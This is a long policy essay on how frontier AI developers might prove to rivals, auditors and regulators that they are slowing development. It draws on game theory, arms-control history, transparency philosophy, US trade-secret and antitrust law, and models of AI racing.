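If only A opens itself to inspection, B's promise gains some force, because B must now slow down if A does. B could still cheat, since nobody can check B. A's own condition also remains unmet, so A would be doing more than it promised if it slowed down.

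The last row suggests that checks alone would not solve the problem. Even when each developer can check the other, both may keep racing because each is waiting for the other to slow down first. They also need to agree on when to start slowing down. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers pause together when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its offer left all three open.

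If every company will prove its restraint only when its rivals do, a company that hides its conduct keeps its rivals' condition from being met. This might suggest that a company may make its restraint depend on what its rivals do, but not its willingness to let them verify that restraint.

The best reply is that "I will open up if you do" doesn't lead to the same deadlock, because evaluators can confirm that a company has let them in, whereas a training run is easy to hide. Two companies could sign an agreement on the same afternoon and admit evaluators the next morning. So the deadlock shows that developers need to become checkable, but it doesn't settle whether any of them must do so alone. Being checkable is a burden, and a company may reasonably want its rivals to bear it too.

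How much that matters depends on how much a developer loses by opening up first. In the assurance game, each developer scores 7 if both race and 9 if both hold back, while one that holds back alone scores 0. Suppose that both are racing, and let *r* be the probability that the rival responds to a first move by doing the same. A developer that restrains itself first can expect 9*r*, which beats 7 only if *r* is above about 78 per cent. A developer that opens up first, while still racing, loses *c* points. If the rival then opens up too and both hold back, it gains 2 points. Opening up first is therefore worthwhile whenever 2*r* is greater than *c*, so if the loss is half a point, *r* only has to be above 25 per cent. But if the loss is 3 points, because opening up gives away methods that let others catch up, it is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to respond.

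The reciprocal view is therefore strong for disclosures that would burden a developer heavily, but weak for those that would burden it little. A developer that refuses to make even the less burdensome disclosures until its rivals do must think they are very unlikely to respond in kind.

### What followed Anthropic's first move

A defender of waiting can add that a company that has given away its openness has nothing left to bargain with. Anthropic tested this in September when it committed to embedded evaluators without asking for anything in return. By the middle of the month, Sam Altman had called the idea "great" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

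*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his own first step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If that is fair, the accord gave rivals little they could check. Altman, too, had only promised to follow. Still, Anthropic lost no visible bargaining power by moving first, and its largest American rival endorsed the move within days.

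Amodei calls his theory of why rivals copy good practices the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. He notes Amodei's admission that a company can improve others' practices without being in the lead, though less powerfully. This makes the fear of losing ground a weaker reason to keep evaluators out, because a developer that fell slightly behind by letting them in would keep some of its influence over other companies.

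### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, addressed a similar choice between waiting and going first in the nuclear arms race. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Each side's threats were provoking equal threats from the other, and Osgood thought conciliation could be reciprocated in the same way. One side would make a small conciliatory move on its own and invite the other to respond. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes how the first side would announce its moves in advance and make larger ones if the other reciprocated. Osgood also wanted the first side to carry out each move on schedule even if the other had promised nothing, to continue for a while without a response, and to choose moves the other could verify.

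Each step in Osgood's approach had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, as Harvard's Belfer Center explains in an account of President Kennedy's use of the idea. Kennedy, who knew Osgood's work, announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests.

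One success, months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, doesn't prove that the method works. Verification was also easier than it would be for AI developers, because atmospheric tests scatter radioactive debris that each side could detect without the other's permission. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A secret slowdown in AI research is more like an underground test, since rivals can't see it from outside. A developer that wanted to follow Osgood would do better to start with disclosure, which rivals can see.

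A developer might begin by announcing that from January it will publish when each new model finishes training and when staff first use it, and ask its rivals to do the same. If they did, it could let an evaluator check those dates against internal records, and then see how it divides its chips between research and customers. If they didn't, it would keep publishing dates for a few more models but take no further steps.

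Osgood's demand for reversibility affects the order in which a company should offer proof. Access for an evaluator, renewed from month to month, belongs early in the sequence because the company can withdraw it and rivals will notice if it does. Anything that would reveal a lasting secret, such as a training method, belongs late, if anywhere, because the company can't take it back once it is published.

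This approach also needs less legal permission than a negotiated slowdown. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. Amodei also expects some kinds of coordination on pace to need government support. A company that admits evaluators on its own, and says publicly that it hopes others will, has not agreed with a competitor on how fast either of them works.

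However, Osgood was writing about two superpowers, whereas several companies in at least two countries are developing frontier AI. If a developer takes its next step only when every rival has matched the last one, the most secretive company decides how open all of them will be. If one match is enough, the developer may disclose a great deal while half its competitors disclose nothing. A sensible middle rule is for the developer to wait only for rivals whose racing would make its own restraint pointless. There may be no such rivals if the restraint is a short delay before using a new model, but for a long pause they may include nearly every company at the frontier.

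Anthropic's policy contains something like the responding half of Osgood's scheme. Williams and Freund report that the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measures if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. If Anthropic extended that promise to disclosure, any rival could make it more open by becoming more open itself. But if every company only matched the others, none would disclose first.

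### When the means of checking do not exist

A developer also has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on what its rivals do. The principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant, holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If nobody can yet verify a slowdown, a developer can hardly have a duty to make its own verifiable.

That may be too pessimistic about what people can already check. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require American companies to pace development today with essentially no further preparation. In one version, a company would have to use perhaps 70 per cent of its computing power to run models for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares.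 They wouldn't have to judge whether research was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety portion, and so would gain little by using it to get ahead. Their proposal is a legal requirement, but a company could voluntarily invite auditors to check the same shares. Such an audit wouldn't satisfy a rival who suspected a hidden data centre, or one in a country whose companies admit no auditors.

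For those harder cases the tools are missing, so "ought implies can" excuses a developer from providing the proof, but not from trying to become able to provide it. A restaurant without a thermometer can't report the temperature of its refrigerator, but that doesn't excuse it from buying one. The duty to try comes from the purpose of the proof, which is mutual restraint, rather than from "ought implies can" itself. A developer that denied any duty to seek mutual restraint could therefore consistently make no effort, but one that has made an offer like Anthropic's could not.

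Nobody sells a finished system for verifying a pause, so developers' duty can only be to help build one. IFP recommends a consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up test sites for AI hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The signatories of the July letter were right that this work needs a government, but it also needs chips, engineers and working data centres, and the frontier companies have plenty of all three.

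The reasons for reciprocity are weak here. Lending engineers or a few racks of chips to a test site reveals no training methods and gives up almost none of a company's lead. Competitors who contribute nothing would also benefit, which is unfair, but under Murphy's principle their failure to contribute excuses a company only from doing more than its own share.

The means of verification can also be missing partly because developers haven't created demand for them. When Anthropic changed its policy in February, it argued that broader outside review of its risk reports wasn't feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could do more to help create such organizations, for instance by committing to work with them, so that potential reviewers would know they had a customer. By November the company had evaluators working inside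 it. Their job is wider than reviewing reports, but some came from organizations that already existed, so the lack of established reviewers can't have been quite as great an obstacle as Anthropic's argument suggested.

A developer can make some preparations without new tools or any disclosure. Anthropic's scaling policy includes a plan to keep comprehensive, centralized logs of all critical AI development work, mainly to look for security threats and misbehaviour by people or models. If rivals later opened up, a developer could also use such logs to show them what it had done earlier, provided it could satisfy them that nobody had altered the files. A developer that keeps no such records may never be able to prove its present restraint, and it could not use that inability as an excuse, because it chose not to keep them.

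## The view that proof is owed to independent bodies, not to rivals

On this view, a developer must let a body outside the industry verify its restraint, either an auditor that all sides trust or a public authority with legal powers, and its rivals learn only what that body concludes. Similarly, taxpayers owe their fair share to their fellow citizens, but in most countries only the tax office sees the figures. The developer must accept this check even if its competitors refuse one, but it never has to hand its records to the companies best placed to exploit them.

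### Secrecy and deception

The philosopher Onora O'Neill supplied much of the reasoning for this view in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, though she was discussing professions and public institutions. British institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever, but the public didn't seem to trust them more. This didn't surprise O'Neill, who argued that openness ends secrecy, but that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and people can deceive while publishing a great deal. People who know that everything they write will become public may be less truthful, as employers are when they write bland references.

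By this standard, a developer can keep its training methods secret without deceiving anyone, but it does deceive if it publishes hundreds of pages about its models and leaves out an awkward training run. Amodei came close to conceding the problem in September when he wrote that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Brittney Ball noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

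O'Neill wanted institutions to give their accounts to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. In later papers, such as "Linking Trust to Trustworthiness" (2018), she argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that they can judge for themselves. What counts as such evidence depends on who receives it. Most citizens could make no sense of a log of every job that ran on a developer's chips, but an auditor could notice a missing day and ask an engineer why.

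C. Thi Nguyen's "Transparency is Surveillance" (2021) takes O'Neill's criticism further. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can follow. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons that the public will accept. Or they may stop acting on their real reasons and do only what they can explain, which Nguyen considers worse.

Suppose a developer's researchers want to delay a model because its behaviour on long tasks looks wrong to people who have trained ten others. They couldn't justify the delay to the public on that basis. If the company had to defend every delay in public, it might hold models back only when a test score crossed some line, because a score is easy to defend, and release the model that worried its staff most. An evaluator who understood training could hear the researchers' reason and question it. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes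 corruption and bias, but argues that it also weakens expert judgment.

Both philosophers give reasons for not relying on publication. Their reasons for keeping records from rivals are much weaker, because rivals are experts who would understand a training log. Nguyen's second argument raises a problem for using outside evaluators. He says that some reasons belong to a community and make little sense to people who lack its experience. An evaluator who visits for a week may miss these reasons. Staying for a year may help the evaluator grasp them, but the evaluator may also come to see things as the company does.

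### One schedule and three recipients

The case for keeping records from rivals is mainly legal. A compute schedule, for example, shows how many chips a developer will give to each training run, week by week, for the next six months. It would be good evidence of a planned pause, but it would also reveal when the developer's next large model will start training, how big it will be and roughly when customers will get it.

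The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects such a document only if the information in it is valuable because others don't know it, and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Publishing the schedule ends that protection, and any competitor may then use what it reads. Protection can continue if the developer instead gives the schedule to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because sharing a secret only with people who have agreed to keep it confidential is a reasonable measure.

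A developer can also show a regulator its trade secrets and keep them legally protected, if the law promises confidentiality beforehand. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered health and safety data on pesticides that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that Monsanto had a property right in its trade secrets, and that the government might have to pay compensation for disclosing data it had received while a statute promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. However, this protection only lets a developer sue after a leak, and a lawsuit can't undo what a competitor has learned about its training methods.

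A rival could also sign a confidentiality agreement, but sharing the information might then violate competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, though courts allow competitors to exchange some information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court said an exchange is more suspect when the information is current or about the future, specific, and unavailable to the public. A compute schedule sent privately to a rival has all of these features.

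The suspicion has a sound basis. If developer A learns that developer B will have no new model before June, A can delay its own release and keep its prices high until May. Their customers are then worse off, even though neither company has promised the other anything.

An auditor can give rivals a conclusion without disclosing the developer's training schedule. For example, it might tell them that the developer carried out no training run above a stated size between January and March. If the auditor forwarded the schedule, a court could treat it as a go-between in an exchange of information among competitors.

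| Who receives the schedule | Trade secret protection | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | Can continue if the rival agrees to confidentiality | High, because the plans are current, specific and private |
| An auditor | Can continue under a confidentiality agreement | Low if the auditor passes on only a conclusion |
| The public | Ends | Usually low, but higher if the developer is inviting rivals to follow |

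Publication carries some risk under competition law because companies can collude through public statements. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, based partly on what its chief executive had said on a call with investors.

Using an auditor doesn't remove the conflict between reassuring rivals and competing with them, because the recent, specific information that gives the most assurance is also the information that competition lawyers least want competitors to have. US antitrust agencies used to tell health care providers that they could safely share data on prices and wages if a third party collected it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that assurance in 2023, and frontier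 AI developers would struggle to meet its terms anyway. There are too few of them to hide one company's data in an average, and data more than three months old would do little to reassure a rival deciding whether to hold back now.

### The subscribers' suit

In September 2026, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini asked a federal court in California to treat the developers' public calls for a slowdown as an illegal agreement. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times their provable losses).

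The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the approving replies from the heads of the other companies as acceptance. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also argue the coordination began to take shape months earlier, citing the July letter from AI company employees. They do not allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

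Amodei anticipated the legal problem and wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. If that argument succeeds, careful companies will avoid asking in public whether their plans are legal.

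Press reports of the case cover only its filing. A federal class action usually takes many months to reach a first ruling on whether it may proceed, so the court has probably not yet tested the allegations.

Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. Their complaint is about "collective restraint". Their argument would therefore pose little risk to a developer that set its own limit and had an auditor confirm it. The risk would be greater if the developer made its limit depend on its rivals' limits, as a developer in an assurance game has reason to do.

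### What an auditor can lawfully arrange

Nicholas Felstead, who studies competition law and AI, examined that harder case in June, before the suit. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), he explains that US courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop making and selling something.

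Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risks are catastrophic and fall on people who are not party to any sale, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

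Felstead's analysis gives limited support to using an intermediary. Competition law raises little concern if each developer decides alone whether to pause, but a formal agreement between developers carries serious legal risk. As a middle option, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead calls this "more defensible", but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. He also points out that the features that make a pause credible, including verification and penalties for defecting, would help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed.

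If a statute required the pause, most of this trouble would disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This is a strong reason to prefer a public authority to a private auditor when a developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do. The authority could set the limit, check compliance and punish breaches without developers having to agree on anything with each other.

Competition law may also have limited joint work that involves no pause. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. He considers two laws that Congress could build on:

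- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research a hearing under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could cover warnings about dangerous models, but sharing a warning is much less than agreeing to stop work.

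Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them in advance how officials view a plan. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most of the experts in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance such as these letters to an antitrust exemption. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, since they could then do the same for whatever social goal was in fashion.

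Some of that guidance may be coming. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

An antitrust exemption for AI companies has some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in September. The administration was hostile to the request, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) were also critical, calling the request a ruse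 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Developers need no antitrust waiver to let an auditor in, so none of this excuses them from doing so. The companies may also have more room to work together than they imply. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing avenues offer them some protection.

### Why a rival should believe the auditor

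A rival that relies on an auditor's word has to trust someone the developer chose and perhaps pays. O'Neill accepted that people eventually have to trust someone, however elaborate the checks.

How much a doubtful auditor is worth to a rival can be calculated roughly. In the assurance game set out earlier, a rival should hold back only if it is at least 7/8 sure, or 87.5 per cent, that the developer is holding back too. Suppose it starts out 60 per cent sure. An auditor then reports that the developer is keeping its word. Assume that the auditor always clears an honest developer, and let *w* be the probability that it also clears one that is cheating. By Bayes' rule, the rival's confidence should now be

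0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*w*).

If the auditor is honest and misses one breach in ten, *w* is 0.1 and confidence rises to about 94 per cent, which is enough. Now suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the developer has captured the auditor, who would then approve anything. Then *w* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and confidence rises only to about 84 per cent. The rival should keep racing, even if the developer is honest and the audit was excellent. In this example, the report stops being useful once the rival thinks the chance of capture exceeds about one in eight.

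To fix this, the developer has to change how the auditor is chosen, because a captured auditor would approve any additional records too. Companies in commercial arbitration often deal with mutual suspicion by each appointing one arbitrator and letting those two choose a third. Brazil and Argentina, which had long distrusted each other's nuclear programmes, went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants.

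AI developers could not copy ABACC exactly, because an inspector employed by a rival would bring back plans that competition law is meant to stop rivals from sharing. But each developer could nominate people from outside the industry and have the right to reject nominees it didn't trust. The developers would have to agree on the inspection body, but not on how fast anyone trains models.

A public authority would be more independent of the companies, but no authority is neutral for everyone. A Chinese developer would have little reason to believe a US agency that vouched for a US company, or to let that agency inspect its own chips. A national authority could reassure companies under the same government, but checks between countries would need a joint body or something like it.

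### Who chooses the checker

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators because he thinks companies should not choose who checks them. Amodei had cited a precedent in banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf answers that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He believes Amodei is sincere, but still expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

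Karpf's most concrete argument is about pay. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff doing similar work beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects evaluators either to leave for the industry or to be hopelessly outmatched. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

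The pay argument alone would also count against government bank supervisors, who earn less than bankers and sometimes later join banks. Voluntary evaluators differ from these supervisors because they lack legal power, so a developer can choose not to invite them back after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Karpf compares Amodei's plan to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The comparison supports only part of his case. US law already required Enron, as a listed company, to have its accounts audited, so a legal requirement alone was not enough. Enron's management chose and paid the auditor, and in 2000 it paid Andersen more for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent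 directors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a board to inspect auditors.

Better evidence about who should choose an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of the readings. Auditors hired by the factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors working under the new arrangement reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement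 came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging whether an engineer was doing safety research. Still, auditors from the same profession reported very differently depending on the terms of their employment.

Karpf is therefore right that a developer should not control its own checker, but that is no reason to admit nobody until the government appoints someone. Fortune reported that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and an evaluator whom the company can dismiss may still see something that nobody outside would have seen. Karpf might answer that a weak check does harm if legislators treat it as a reason not to act. That could happen, though in November, after Anthropic had admitted its own embedded evaluators, Amodei called for a law that would make them compulsory. Karpf, however, thinks Anthropic supports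 only regulation that would impose its existing practices on its competitors.

A developer that accepts Karpf's criticism can act on much of it without waiting for Congress. It can prepay several years of fees into a fund it doesn't control, let an outside panel pick the evaluators, and bar itself from hiring them for some time after. It can also sign away its right to dismiss them early, and agree that they will tell the public if it denies them access.

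## The view that secrecy is the safer course

A developer's secrets may protect other people, although the earlier arguments treated secrecy mainly as protection for the developer, which must give up some of it so that others can trust it. Rivals that learn what the developer can do may race harder, and if its methods reach a company or government that isn't exercising restraint, its own restraint may achieve nothing. On this view, disclosure can be wrong even when it does the developer no harm.

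### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where a team can speed up by skipping precautions. The model has three ingredients:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
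- The safety level is a number that the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team scores 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success.

The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the AI first. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

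Suppose two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.05. The team gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay at full safety.

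If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it will probably lose. Extra danger matters to it only in the rare cases where it wins, so it cuts its precautions to improve its chances. With these numbers, each team's best safety level is half its capability.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them decides everything. The weaker team can still win by cutting more precautions than the leader does. It gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept almost any risk to win. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety level until it equals the gap. (With less enmity, the leader's level is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.)

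Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.4. When neither team knows either capability, A wins safely. When each knows only its own, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.7, so A wins with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. When both teams know both capabilities, the gap of 0.2 forces A to lower its safety level to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. But if B's capability were only 0.4, the same knowledge would remove the danger, because B could not catch up.

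Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Its own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

A developer can't forget what it knows about its own models, so secrecy can at best stop rivals from learning each other's capabilities. With two teams, that lowers the risk by about 8 percentage points. With five, which is closer to the real number of frontier developers, it makes almost no difference. Secrecy can even raise the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, two teams face a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67 per cent risk when they also know each other's.

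### Races that depend on luck

In that model the team with the best score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added for a race between two states. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*dg*)),

where *d* is the decisiveness of the race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 per cent when *d* is 1, but to 88 per cent when *d* is 20. As *d* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the earlier one.

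Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier result that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, but only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. At lower decisiveness, public knowledge is safer. In the example they plot, where enmity is 0.9, the switch comes when decisiveness (*d*) is 6. When *d* is close to zero, nobody cuts corners with either kind of knowledge.

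The reversal happens because luck makes cutting corners less useful. Two states that know they are evenly matched soon restore their precautions once cutting them improves their chances only slightly. States that can't see each other react more slowly, and one that believes it is weak still has reason to gamble.

The paper's historical cases support both disclosure and secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by quickly building intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. If the Soviet government had credibly shown how few it had, it might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that they were narrowly behind in space, and they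 sped up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because each has several other explanations.

According to the paper, a race becomes more decisive as the technology matures and researchers grow surer of what their effort will achieve. That probably describes frontier AI better in 2026 than in 2023. If developers are only a few months apart and expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage, they have a serious argument for not telling rivals exactly how good their unreleased models are.

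### Capability and restraint

Both models vary what the teams know about each other's capability, but neither varies what they know about each other's chosen safety level. That safety level represents restraint in these models, and restraint is what a developer would be trying to prove.

The difference is large even under the models' assumptions. Suppose A's capability is still 1.6 and B's is still 1.4, both teams know this, and enmity falls to 0.5, so that each team gains something from the other's success. If both race, A's safety level is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. Now suppose A decides to take full precautions.

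| | A's safety level | B's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.4 | 0.2 | A | 60 per cent |
| A holds back and B doesn't know | 1 | 0.2 | B | 80 per cent |
| A holds back and B can see it | 1 | just under 0.8 | B | just over 20 per cent |
| Both hold back and can check each other | 1 | 1 | A | 0 per cent |

Secret restraint gives the worst result in the table. B keeps cutting corners to beat a competitor that has already stopped, and wins with hardly any precautions. When B can see A's restraint, it still overtakes A but no longer needs to take such risks.

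In the last row, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 if they race. B could score almost 0.8 by cheating, so the agreement lasts only if A would notice in time to respond. If B thought A's success was as bad as a disaster, it would gain nothing from keeping the agreement, and no amount of checking would help.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, and they admit that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. In their model, then, a developer has a reason to hide its capability but not its restraint.

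Proving restraint often also reveals information about a developer's models. A developer that proves it is keeping a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days also tells its rivals that the model exists. If OpenAI had announced its pause in September while it was still going on, competitors might have concluded that its newest models were strong enough to worry it, and that this was a good moment to catch up.

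Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* why proving restraint tends to reveal so much else. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, or that no hidden team is working on one, it may have to produce a great deal of evidence about everything else it is doing. One way to limit this disclosure is to account for something finite, such as computing power. If a developer accounted for 95 per cent of its declared chips, which it could do without publishing any test scores, at most the other 5 per cent and any undeclared chips could be used for forbidden work.

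### Inspections that help an enemy

An inspection might give a hostile party useful information even if it revealed nothing about the strength of a developer's models. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) study this problem by asking why countries so seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement would save both sides a lot of money. They find the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

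Their model has one country that might arm and another that might monitor it. Monitoring has two effects. It makes secret arming easier to catch, and it may also teach the monitoring country things that would help it in a war or an arms race. An agreement must therefore meet two requirements:

- Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating isn't worth trying. This sets a minimum level of openness. The minimum is higher when cheating would work quickly or bring a large advantage.
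- Monitoring must not teach the other side so much that it would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. This sets a maximum.

If the minimum level of monitoring is above the maximum, the two countries cannot reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one. If monitoring revealed only compliance, there would be no maximum, and they could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

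In the prisoner's dilemma version of the earlier game, a developer gains 1 point by breaking an agreement and loses 2 if its rival finds out and returns to racing. The rival must therefore catch at least half of all breaches to deter them. If inspectors could do that by counting chips, an agreement would be easy to reach. But if they had to read the training code, and seeing it would make the rival prefer racing to keeping the agreement, the developer would be right to refuse.

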